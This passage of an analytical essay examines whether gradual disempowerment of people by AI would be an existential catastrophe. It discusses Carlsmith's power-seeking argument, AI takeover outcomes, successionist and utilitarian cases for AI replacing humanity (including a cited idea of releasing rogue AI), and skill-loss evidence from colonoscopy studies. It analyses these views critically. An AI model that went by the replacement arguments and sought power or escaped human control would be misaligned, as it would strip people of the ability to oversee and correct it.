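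Much of the project would continue in a comfortable AI-run society. Families and traditions could flourish, and people could still study science even if AI systems made all the discoveries. But people could hardly pursue the hope for a better society, because they could no longer change the one they had. AI systems might improve it for them, but people would have no part in bringing that about. The passage Bostrom quotes doesn't settle whether people must direct the project or only take part in it, so it leaves open whether this loss would end the project. Adams's view suggests that such a society loses something, but it would be hard to show from that view that it loses nearly everything.

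### The case against counting it

Bostrom's definition concerns the potential for desirable development and does not require people to direct that development. Handing decisions to something wiser might make a good future more likely. Bostrom thinks a technologically mature civilisation may be fairly safe, partly because it would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, and so could foresee dangers better. If an AI system can prevent wars and engineered plagues that people would have blundered into, keeping it out of the decisions leaves people exposed to those disasters.

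Cody Fenwick (2025), in a profile of gradual disempowerment for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that some versions might look like a utopia, with people flourishing while benevolent AI systems manage society expertly. He lists the view that such a future might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives, as one reason to doubt that the problem is pressing. He worries that people might hand over control unintentionally, in a way few would endorse.

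In a January 2025 comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Matthew Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett expects people to live off their property and investments, as retired people do today, with the law protecting them from much more powerful AI systems. He also argues that the interests of AI systems may matter.

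One reply was that chimpanzees could never have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. Another was that AI systems would eventually own everything if they earned higher returns on their capital than people did. Both replies are about whether the comfort would last, so they don't show that anything would be wrong if it did. A more direct problem with the comparison to aristocrats is that they lost power to other people, and their descendants can still vote. In relative disempowerment, humanity as a whole loses influence and no other people gain it.

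Several forum commenters share Barnett's conclusion. One, replying to *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, distinguishes a world where people receive less than 1 per cent of income but live very well from one of permanent poverty and oppression. The commenter calls the first "OK" and considers it more or less the default outcome. Under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one commenter says disempowerment is fine if a better and smarter system takes over. Another calls it a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself". These are brief opinions, but they show that the disagreement is partly about values, since people who expect the same future still disagree about whether it is a disaster.

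### Deep Utopia

In his later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what might happen if people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. The world becomes "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical purpose requires human effort, and human nature becomes fully malleable. Bostrom asks what the point of human existence would be in this "solved world".

According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom calls most earlier utopias shallow. They still had scarcity and disease, but they shared goods fairly and gave everyone good health care. Bostrom imagines a world without scarcity or disease. He thinks the question of what to do without a job is relatively superficial, because people could develop a culture of leisure. He is more concerned with "deep redundancy", where effort is pointless outside work too. For instance, nobody would need to exercise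 if tiny machines in the body kept everyone fit.

Bostrom does not endorse everything he describes. *Book review* (2024), on the blog Bayesian Investor, finds him relatively cautious about recommending particular features of a utopia. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a press account in which Bostrom compares his book to a particle accelerator, because he smashed values together to study what they are made of. But if he thought the end of useful human work was already an existential catastrophe, he would be unlikely to present this world as AI going right.

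*Deep Utopia* gives much less support to the view that losing control is harmless. Hanson reads it as being about how people might want to live with "full eternal control of extremely competent AI", and the press account says that Bostrom imagines AI doing exactly what we ask. On this reading, people in the solved world have lost their purpose but are still in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could stay in charge for long once nobody needed them. If the book assumes control from the start, it cannot answer that doubt.

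### If control is a means

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, mostly defends human control as a means to the future people want. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if people stay in charge and decide that the best future is full of beings very unlike themselves, they can create that future. If they lose control, they will get what they would have wanted only by luck. He expects that competition will, by default, favour beings that pursue growth for its own sake.

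Duvenaud thinks that whatever we want to achieve, a good outcome probably ends with control "mostly handed off" to AI. His condition is that people would, on reflection, approve of how things were being run if the AI systems asked them. So even Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, doesn't think a comfortable society without human decision-makers has to be a catastrophe. The society the paper describes would probably fail his condition, because most of its economy serves ends that nobody would endorse.

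Duvenaud also considers an argument for giving up control over future values. If people a thousand years ago had fixed their values forever, we would think they had made a terrible mistake, and future beings may think the same about us. Duvenaud calls this an optical illusion. We measure moral progress by closeness to our own standards, so the past looks worse the further back we go, and the future may look worse to us as well. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objects that this assumes there are no moral facts independent of what people believe. If there are, fixing our values today could be like fixing our views on natural science in the year 1000. Duvenaud replies that AI successors would not, by default, care about those facts.

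Someone who agrees with Wiblin about moral facts doesn't have to favour giving up control. If AI systems could discover moral truths that we have missed, we would have a strong reason to ask for their advice, but we could keep the power to reject it. Bostrom's uncertainty about value is a reason not to fix either our present values or an AI system's values permanently.

If control matters only as a means, losing it is bad only to the extent that it makes outcomes worse. Drifting into an economy that serves no one could then be an existential catastrophe, while putting a reliably wise and benevolent AI system in charge could be an improvement. Anyone who opposed putting such a system in charge would have to show that it was less wise or less reliable than it seemed.

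### If control is an end

Other writers think that losing control is bad even if everything turns out well. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) calls the loss of autonomy an existential risk because it would make people "something lesser, more akin to a slave". It points out that defenders of slavery said enslaved people were happy. The American politician James Henry Hammond described them as "happy, content, unaspiring". Contentment could not justify slavery even where it was real, and it can't prove that a society without control has lost nothing. But the paper defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life. People in a comfortable society without control might keep that capacity, choosing their partners, beliefs and pastimes while having no say in where civilisation was going.

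The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that a superintelligent AI would make us unfree even if it never harmed us or interfered with us. He uses Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in its choices. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A dog whose kind owner lets it run free all day is still dominated in this sense, because the owner can end that freedom at any time.

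Sparrow considers an AI system that acts only after listening to our deliberations. A democratic government does something similar, but citizens can ultimately overthrow it, and he doubts that we could overthrow a superintelligence. For us to be free, the system would have to be unable to act against our interests, even if it never wanted to harm us. He doubts that we could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Trying might also be dangerous, because the system's fixed idea of our interests could come to differ from our own. He concludes that we have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

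Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument may also apply to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in our choices at will, and we could never overthrow God. If domination is always bad, we should want God not to exist, so anyone who would welcome God's existence must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also points out that agents can be unable to form certain desires, as most of us could not want to torture a child for fun. An AI system could therefore be an agent even if it were built to be unable to turn on us.

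Sparrow could accept the conclusion about God. He could also say that God is good by definition, while an AI system might not be. But then his objection to AI is that it might treat us badly, and control is again a means of preventing that. Luck's comparison is useful because it separates a dislike of being ruled from a fear of being ruled badly. Anyone who would object even to a perfectly good ruler values control as an end.

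Even if control is valuable as an end, losing it is an existential catastrophe only if the loss of value is drastic. If the threshold on Greaves's test is half, and two flourishing worlds differ only in whether people are in charge, the loss of control is a catastrophe only if the world without it is worth less than half as much as the other. That is a strong claim, because almost everyone who has ever lived had no noticeable influence over the direction of civilisation, and few people think this removed most of the value of their lives. Someone might answer that earlier generations at least belonged to a species that set its own course, but they would need to explain why that is worth as much as everything else in a good life put together.

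### Delegation that people can withdraw

It also matters whether people could take back control. A city that hires a company to run its buses still controls the service if it can end the contract and find another operator.

| | People can take control back | People cannot take control back |
|---|---|---|
| Control is a means | A gain if AI decides better, and people can correct it if not | A bet on the AI systems' goals and judgement |
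| Control is an end | Little or no loss, since people are still in charge | A certain loss, however well AI decides |

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, delegating decisions to AI is not in itself permanent disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. All three can weaken without any change in the law. Fenwick imagines a company board that overrules its AI systems and then sees the share price collapse because the systems had a far better strategy. The board still has the legal right to decide, but it will be reluctant to use it again.

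Duvenaud would be satisfied if people would approve of what the AI systems had done. Sparrow also requires that people be able to resist if they disapprove. A contented population could meet Duvenaud's condition and still be completely powerless. Its approval would also mean little if the AI systems had shaped the values people used to judge them.

If control is only a means, an irreversible handover might sometimes be the better choice, because people might otherwise take control back in a panic, or a small group might seize it. But as with a wish made to Bostrom's genie, people would have to judge the AI systems' goals and wisdom correctly beforehand, because they could not act on anything they learned afterwards.

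## Whose potential counts, people's or that of any intelligent successor?

A permanent handover of control to AI systems could turn out badly for people and very well for the systems that replace them. Bostrom's definition covers the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which may include those systems. Whether such a future counts as an existential catastrophe under his definition therefore depends partly on what the systems are like, especially whether they are conscious.

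### Bostrom on replacement by machines

In his FAQ, Bostrom says it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe for us to evolve into another species or "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines". It might be one if the new beings had a far lower quality of life than humans. In the 2013 paper, he warns that permanently preventing our species from changing might be a catastrophe, but that warning is about human biology, not machines.

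In the same paper, Bostrom counts replacement by unconscious machines as a flawed realisation, however rich their civilisation is. He also mentions less extreme versions, in which the future contains some consciousness but much less than it could have, or a vast amount of experience that is much poorer in quality than it should have been.

The FAQ compares the successors' lives with ours, while the paper compares the value they realise with what was otherwise possible. Suppose that machines replace us and live twice as well as people do today, but could have lived a thousand times better with the same resources. The FAQ's remark gives no reason to call this a catastrophe, but by the paper's standard it could still be a flawed realisation. So showing that AI successors would be happier than we are is not enough to defend them.

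### Intelligence, sentience and moral agency

Bostrom's definition of "intelligent" includes language, science, technology and cumulative culture, but not consciousness. Unconscious machines with all these abilities could therefore count as humanity in his sense while realising none of its value. This is odd but not contradictory, because Bostrom says that intelligence may be necessary for desirable development but is not sufficient.

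Whether unconscious machines count as humanity affects what we have to prove. If they do, the death of every human being is not human extinction in Bostrom's sense, so to show that it is an existential catastrophe we have to argue that the machines' future is worth very little. If they don't, everyone's death is human extinction, which Bostrom treats as an existential catastrophe without asking how much value comes afterwards.

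Greaves avoids part of this problem by requiring intelligent life to be sentient as well. She thinks humans are special from an impartial point of view for two reasons. We have a much greater capacity for well-being than most other species, and our intelligence has let us raise our numbers and living standards and gives us alone a realistic chance of settling beyond Earth. If other beings with both properties replaced us, that need not be a catastrophe. Unconscious machines lack the capacity for well-being, so if they replaced us, humanity would still count as extinct on her wording.

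But Greaves also notes, crediting Bales, that an AI takeover might turn out well even if the AI felt nothing, because the AI could wipe out humanity and then create large numbers of other beings who live well. For Greaves, the more fundamental aim is that large numbers of beings live well throughout the long future, whether or not they include the civilisation's rulers.

Ord uses yet another test, saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create (quoted in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*). A moral agent is usually understood as a being that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible. An AI system could do brilliant science without being a moral agent, and a digital mind that enjoys its life could be incapable of science. If simple, blissful digital minds replaced us, Bostrom's definition would count this as extinction.

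These cases suggest that deciding who belongs to humanity cannot replace deciding what makes a future valuable. Bostrom seems to accept this in a note, where he says that if helping wild animals is an important value, a mature civilisation that fails to help them could be a flawed realisation, even though the animals are not part of humanity. By the same reasoning, a future in which people keep control but make billions of conscious AI systems miserable could also be a flawed realisation.

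### Carlsmith's sixth premise

Carlsmith's argument about AI risk depends on whether losing power to AI systems would be an existential catastrophe. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilisation could realistically take. In 2021 he gave each of the argument's six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

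| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
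| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022 and called all these numbers unstable. The last premise makes little difference, lowering the result from 5.4 to 5.1 per cent. Someone who thought that disempowerment had only an even chance of being a catastrophe would get 2.7 per cent.

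The missing 5 per cent in the last premise allows for the possibility that the AI systems would create a good future. This might happen if all sufficiently intelligent beings came to want similar things, perhaps because those things are objectively right. Carlsmith doubts that they would, since making a system programmed to lose at chess more intelligent would not lead it to see that it ought to win. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents would converge for other reasons, such as the advantages of cooperation. But he points out that intelligent, strategic humans have committed many atrocities, and that systems much more powerful than we are might gain little by being nice to us. He also allows that the systems might be conscious and happy by default, get what they want, or share some of our values.

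Carlsmith says he has not thought about this premise very much, so the 95 per cent does not rest on a detailed argument. It is also conditional on all the earlier premises, which describe AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions. Gradual disempowerment can happen while every system does what its owner wants, so people who accept his figure could reasonably choose a different one for gradual disempowerment.

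*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Bales's argument that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. It also points out that in one leading mathematical result about power-seeking, "power" means the ability to achieve a range of goals. An AI system might seek that kind of power out of a selfless wish to benefit humanity. To support Carlsmith's last premise, we would therefore need to know what people had lost and what the systems were using their power for.

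### The case for worthy successors

Some people would welcome AI systems as humanity's successors. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a 2026 Vox article by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised in New York the previous September. It was about the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. According to Samuel, these "AI successionists" see AI as the next step in cosmic evolution and believe it could become our moral superior. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued for keeping AI as a tool, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

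Successionists want different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that some, including Faggella, explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people, though his position allows future digital species to replace humanity as we know it. According to *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical article in Truthdig, the computer scientist Richard Sutton goes further, saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist. Inevitability would be a reason not to waste effort on resistance, but it would not make the outcome good.

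In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Robin Hanson argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals living alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He considers future AI systems to be literally our descendants, because Darwinian selection, in its general form, works on anything that tends to cause similar things in future, and human evolution has long been mainly cultural. A novel that leads other writers to produce similar novels therefore has descendants, though not very independent ones. AI systems inherit as much of our culture as they can absorb, and Hanson thinks DNA was only ever a temporary way of passing things on.

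Readers objected that even if the word "descendants" fits AI systems, Hanson had not explained why we should care about such descendants. People love particular children and value capacities that humans share, but they don't usually care about descendants simply because they are descendants. Hanson's definition also includes a computer virus that spreads changed copies of itself, so meeting it doesn't show that a descendant has a life worth living. And he lists doing little harm to one's other descendants among the features that make descendants worth indulging, a criterion on which AI systems that pushed our grandchildren aside would do badly.

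Another argument is that AI could survive where we could not. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into steps, attributes a version of this argument to four speakers. They say biological humans are fragile, think in the short term and are badly suited to interstellar travel, so AI may have to carry life that began on Earth into space. One variant is to send human knowledge and DNA as a time capsule. That might preserve a record of humanity, but not a flourishing civilisation.

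Bostrom's estimates give the argument some force. His lower bound for biological humans in the reachable universe is 10<sup>34</sup> years of life, compared with 10<sup>54</sup> years if most minds run on computers. If both figures are roughly right, nearly all the potential he wants to protect would belong to digital minds. But the larger figure is for emulations of human brains, which many people would regard as human beings in another form. It doesn't measure the value of AI systems trained to do office work.

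### When happiness is cheap

The best-known moral argument for replacement comes from utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being. *Eigenism* (2026) calls it the "temptation of replacement". If digital minds turn out to be cheaper to run than people, faster to multiply and easier to keep happy, replacing people with them would seem to increase total well-being, and humans would look like an inefficient use of resources. According to the paper, the replacement need not be violent. Utilitarians could stand by while economic forces eroded human influence. If people resisted, utilitarians who thought that AI systems mattered morally might even release rogue AI systems to keep humans from locking in control of the long-term future.

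*Eigenism* connects this with what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. However good the lives in one population are, a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living can have a higher total well-being. In a hypothetical case, a billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of 100 billion, and a trillion digital minds with a well-being of 1 each have a total of 1 trillion. A utilitarian who compares populations only by total well-being would have to prefer the digital minds.

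Bostrom's simplified theory of value also adds up lives, but his definition does not necessarily make this replacement acceptable, because he compares a future with what was otherwise possible. If the resources supporting a trillion barely contented minds could have supported a hundred billion excellent ones, with far greater total well-being, the future would still be dismally flawed. This objection would fail if huge numbers of simple minds really were the most efficient way to produce well-being. A purely additive theory would then favour replacing people, and anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject or amend the theory.

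*Eigenism* proposes giving the most moral weight to individuals, human or artificial, who contribute something irreplaceable to the community. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the credit for a joint result according to what each member adds on average. Billions of interchangeable AI systems would each add very little, so creating them would no longer look like a gain. The drawback is that a being's importance then depends on how unusual it is. If two identical minds are in pain, it is hard to see why the pain of each should matter less because the other exists.

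### Reasons for doubt

The case for successors depends on their having experiences, and nobody knows how to check this. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that we have "very little idea" how to identify which artificial systems deserve which kinds of moral concern. A system that describes its joys convincingly may have none, because it could have learned to do so from people's descriptions of theirs in its training data. If we mistakenly treated a conscious system as a tool, we could do it terrible harm, but people still in charge could discover the mistake and stop. If we mistook unconscious machines for conscious ones and they replaced everyone, no one would be left to care about the mistake or correct it.

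This is a reason to delay replacement, but not to prohibit it forever. A permanent ban would also be a decision made without knowing enough, and if conscious digital minds could have had wonderful lives, it might lose most of the value the future could have had.

Even if worthy successors are possible, competition may not produce them. Bostrom similarly argues that if another intelligent species evolved after our extinction, it might not have enough of the qualities we have reason to value. Companies choose AI systems for being cheap and effective. They would get consciousness, kindness or a love of beauty only if these came with the abilities they were paying for, or if customers insisted on them. Someone who wants Faggella's worthy successor therefore has a reason to oppose gradual disempowerment, in which nobody would check whether the AI systems replacing us were worthy.

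People alive now also have claims that successors' happiness may not cancel. Greaves says she is judging replacement "from the impartial point of view", and Bostrom's simplified theory does not distinguish between an existing life and one that might be created instead. Many people do. Parents can be glad their children will outlive them and still object if the children throw them out of the house. On a view that gives priority to existing people, a trillion happy AI systems would not compensate people who had lost their homes and livelihoods to make room for them.

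Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may ultimately be right, and that such systems may have just claims to political rights and autonomy. He denies that humans have "some deep right to power" over the systems they build. But he wants us to take that path deliberately and with full knowledge of what we are doing. Gradual disempowerment fails this condition even if nobody forces anyone, because each company and ministry chooses only to replace its own staff, and humanity as a whole never decides on the result.

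Someone can also want AI systems in charge while believing that only people's potential counts. In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander separates "true successionism", in which AI systems kill people or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which aligned AI systems hold power because this serves people best. He considers true successionism very bad and handoverism plausible. One of his examples of handoverism is an army of AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, which no president could use for a coup. A successionist, unlike a handoverist, needs the AI systems' own lives or achievements to count.

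In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls handoverism deeply unwanted, but says every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who rejects both autocracy and government by AI because he thinks better decisions would not make up for the loss of legitimacy and self-determination. That objection applies even if only people's welfare counts.

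### One course of events, two verdicts

Gradual disempowerment could end in its absolute form, with a small human population getting by in poverty while the machine economy spreads to other stars. The change would be permanent and, for people, drastic. A definition based on people's potential would count this as an existential catastrophe whatever the machines are like, but under Bostrom's definition the answer depends on what they are like.

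| What the AI economy contains | Centred on people | Bostrom's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines and no other new minds | Catastrophe | Flawed realisation |
| Unconscious machines that create many beings who live well | Catastrophe | Possibly no catastrophe |
| Conscious machines with poor lives | Catastrophe | Flawed realisation |
| Conscious machines with excellent lives | Catastrophe | Probably no catastrophe |

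The observable events could be the same in every row, with the same companies replacing the same workers and the same laws ceasing to protect people. The second row also seems unlikely to result from competition, which in an unconscious economy would favor creating happy beings only if they were useful.

The choice also affects Greaves's test, which compares the loss from an event with the loss from humanity's extinction. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation, with 10 coming from people's lives and 90 from AI systems that live well and could carry on without us. Suppose also that disempowerment removes 8 of the 10 and leaves the 90 unchanged. If "humanity" includes the AI systems, its extinction would remove all 100, and the loss from disempowerment is 8 per cent of that. If "humanity" means people alone, its extinction would remove 10, and the loss from disempowerment is 80 per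 cent of that. With a threshold of half, disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if "humanity" means people alone.

In relative disempowerment people live well, so even a definition centred on people does not automatically settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. If the AI systems are conscious and flourishing, humanity in Bostrom's broad sense may be doing better than ever, even though people have almost no say in it.

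We may never learn which row of the table describes the AI systems we have built. But on Bostrom's account, a reasonable suspicion is enough to make something an existential risk. Gradual disempowerment can therefore be one as long as there is a serious chance that the systems feel nothing, even if the outcome would in fact have been good. Successionists who accept his definition would have to reduce that doubt before the change became irreversible.

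## When would the loss be permanent?

Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential, so a terrible loss that people eventually reverse is not an existential catastrophe. Dependence on AI could cause two kinds of loss, and either might be permanent. People could lose the ability to run their society, so that it would collapse if the AI systems failed, or they could lose control of its direction while the systems kept working. The obstacles to recovery would be different in each case.

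### How long is permanent?

Bostrom's standard for permanence is very demanding. He thinks it matters little if humanity is slow to start using its resources well, and he calls even a delay of several million years "brief". Nothing travels faster than light, so he estimates that a mature civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually obtain.

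Suppose people forget how to run their society, live as subsistence farmers for a thousand years, and then regain everything they lost. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the interruption takes up a millionth of that time. It might be the worst disaster in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. The same is true of a thousand years of rule by AI systems, if people then take back control with prospects as good as before.

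However, Bostrom makes his remark about delay while discussing flawed realisation, and it applies less well to a collapse. A society reduced to farming could not deflect an asteroid. If, for illustration, such a society faced a one-in-a-million chance each year of a natural disaster that would kill everyone, its chance of extinction would be about 0.1 per cent over a thousand years, 63 per cent over a million and 95 per cent over three million. A collapse that lasted that long would probably end in extinction rather than recovery.

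Permanence is also hard to establish. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a certain date does not prove a loss is permanent. A low estimated chance of recovery does not prove it either, since unlikely things sometimes happen. A historian could report that survivors had not rebuilt after 300 years, but to call the collapse permanent, she would have to explain why they never would.

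### What could stop people rebuilding?

Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people would not rebuild, and Bostrom mentions three possible reasons in a note. The collapse might permanently destroy a resource that rebuilding requires, the human gene pool might degenerate beyond repair, or someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation that nobody could erase from human knowledge.

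A failure of AI systems would not obviously cause any of these. The dangerous discovery comes closest. If the collapse began because small groups could use AI to launch devastating attacks, survivors who rebuilt their computers might face the same attacks again.

Lost skills are a weaker explanation for a permanent loss, because people once developed all these skills with nobody to teach them. Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago. If survivors had to start again from farming and progressed at the same pace, they would need about a hundred-thousandth of the time the Earth may have left. They might be slower, because earlier generations used up the easiest coal, oil and ores to reach, or faster, because they would know what was possible and could salvage metal, tools and books.

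Lost records would make recovery slower. Paper books can last for centuries without electricity, but people need working computers to read digital files. A society that left all its engineering to AI systems might also stop writing manuals for people, leaving survivors with machines that no document explained. They would have to repeat the research, which could take generations, but the laws of physics and chemistry would not have changed.

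Food is the most urgent problem. Synthetic fertiliser helps feed about half the world's people, or roughly 4 billion. If AI systems ran the fertiliser factories, the gas supply and the shipping, and nobody could restart them before food stocks ran out, billions might die. Yet if 4 billion people survived, the population would be about the size it was in the mid-1970s. Even if 99 per cent of people died, as in the war Parfit imagines, some 80 million would be left today.

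The number of deaths alone therefore does not rule out recovery. Famine could still do lasting damage in other ways, because hungry people eat seed grain and slaughter breeding animals, and engineers searching for food do not repair power stations.

Survivors would also have to work together. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society may keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge but be unable to get them where they are needed. If communications fail, repair crews cannot coordinate, which prolongs the outage. Backup systems that look separate may fail together because they all rely on the same network. These dependencies help explain how a local fault could become a worldwide collapse, but people in one town can often still organise themselves when national systems have failed.

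A collapse would be permanent only if it prevented recovery everywhere. Communities differ in how much they rely on complex infrastructure, and Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in different political systems. He notes that the European Union has stricter laws and the Chinese state keeps tight control, while the United States takes a largely voluntary approach. If even one country had kept enough engineers, doctors and working factories, other countries could eventually learn from it.

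The loss could also be permanent if civilisation kept collapsing. Bostrom says a cycle of collapse and recovery needs an unusual cause, one that is strong enough to bring down global civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and likely to return each time people rebuild. Dependence on AI might be such a cause. Each new civilisation could invent AI, adopt it under competitive pressure, lose its skills and fall when the systems failed. But each would start from different conditions and might learn from the ruins of the last one. If every new civilisation had an 80 per cent chance of repeating the mistake, the chance of ten in a row repeating it would be about 11 per cent.

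Whether the loss is permanent also depends on what counts as recovery. For Sienicki and Sienicki, survivors recover if they regain enough capacity for a viable human future, even if they don't restore today's institutions or technology. Bostrom's classification is stricter, because it counts a society that never reaches technological maturity as permanently stagnated. On his account, a stable farming society with good schools but no prospect of further progress might be an existential catastrophe even if it seemed viable.

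### How fast would the skills disappear?

Suppose AI systems take over a job that people used to do unaided, and training for new people stops on the same day. If careers last 40 years and the workforce is spread evenly across career stages, one-fortieth of the original workers retire each year. Half have retired after 20 years, and all after 40.

Experience disappears even faster, because the most experienced workers retire first. The original workforce has an average of 20 years of unaided practice. The people still working 20 years later were all in the first half of their careers when AI took over, so they average only 10. Half as many workers with half as much experience each have a quarter of the original total. In general, the share of unaided experience left after *t* years is

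(1 − *t*/40)<sup>2</sup>

| Years since training stopped | Original workers still working | Their average unaided experience | Share of total unaided experience left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 years | 100% |
| 10 | 75% | 15 years | 56% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 years | 25% |
| 30 | 25% | 5 years | 6% |
| 40 | 0% | None left | 0% |

These figures are optimistic in that they ignore forgetting. People still working after 20 years would not have done the job unaided in all that time, unless they had practised. On the other hand, retired workers could return in an emergency, and some might live another 20 years or more.

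Continuing to train even a few people would make a large difference. Suppose that 5 per cent of the usual number of trainees still learn to work unaided. After 40 years the society has 5 per cent of its original skilled workforce, and it can keep that number indefinitely. If the AI systems then fail, and each skilled person can train four others in five years, the workforce reaches 25 per cent of its old size after five years and exceeds its old size within ten. Starting from 0.1 per cent, the workforce would recover in less than 25 years.

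This assumes that someone can feed the teachers and students in the meantime, which might not be possible if the missing skill is running the food supply. Even so, lost skills mainly affect how long recovery takes and how many people die before it is complete. They would make the loss permanent only if something else prevented people from ever relearning them.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

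Some evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. AI software can detect possible growths during the examination, but doctors who come to rely on it might find fewer adenomas when they work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites only one study with direct evidence of such skill loss.

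That study (Budzyń et al., 2025) covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced the software into routine practice. It compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the change. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before the change (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower.

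A fall of that size matters to patients, but the study cannot show that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the research ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so the season changed as well. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in colonoscopies without it, as quoted by the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network.

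A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three outpatient clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the lining of the colon) of 5 millimetres or more.

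| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues took it away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. This is somewhat reassuring about deskilling, but the researchers had expected the improvement to last, and it did not clearly do so.

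This trial was not randomised either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise, so they do not rule out a moderate loss of skill. The trial also had no comparison group of beginners who never used AI, so it could not have detected whether the software slowed beginners' learning.

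The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were working without AI while their clinics were using it routinely, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who expect software to catch what they miss might pay less attention on days without it, then become attentive again once it is permanently gone. That would be a change of habit, which is much easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. A study by Okumura and colleagues is also evidence against deskilling, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls it "a reassuring signal".

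These studies don't come close to measuring what a whole society would lose. They followed a few dozen people, all of whom trained in a profession that still teaches the skill. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth, but they still knew how to perform a colonoscopy and could teach others. A randomised trial could show more convincingly whether AI weakens an individual's skills, but it would not show what happens when a profession trains no one for 40 years.

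Temporary bans and outages have a similar limitation. They can reveal dependence by showing which services stop, but if most workers learned their jobs before AI, they can go back to their old methods. The same outage would be a far more severe test 40 years after workers stopped being trained in those methods, and no society has yet faced that.

### What could stop people taking back control?

People who lose control to AI systems may still have plenty of food, well-kept records and working hospitals, so they would not face the same obstacles to recovery as survivors of a collapse. To recover, they would need some way to make the economy or the state respond to their wishes again.

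One way people can steer the economy is by withholding something that others need. Kulveit and colleagues list strikes, boycotts, donations and the choice of which industries to work in among the ways people deliberately do so today. A strike is ineffective if AI systems can immediately take over the strikers' work. A boycott has little effect if people do little of the spending. If human consumers made 5 per cent of all purchases and half of them joined a boycott, companies together would lose at most 2.5 per cent of their sales.

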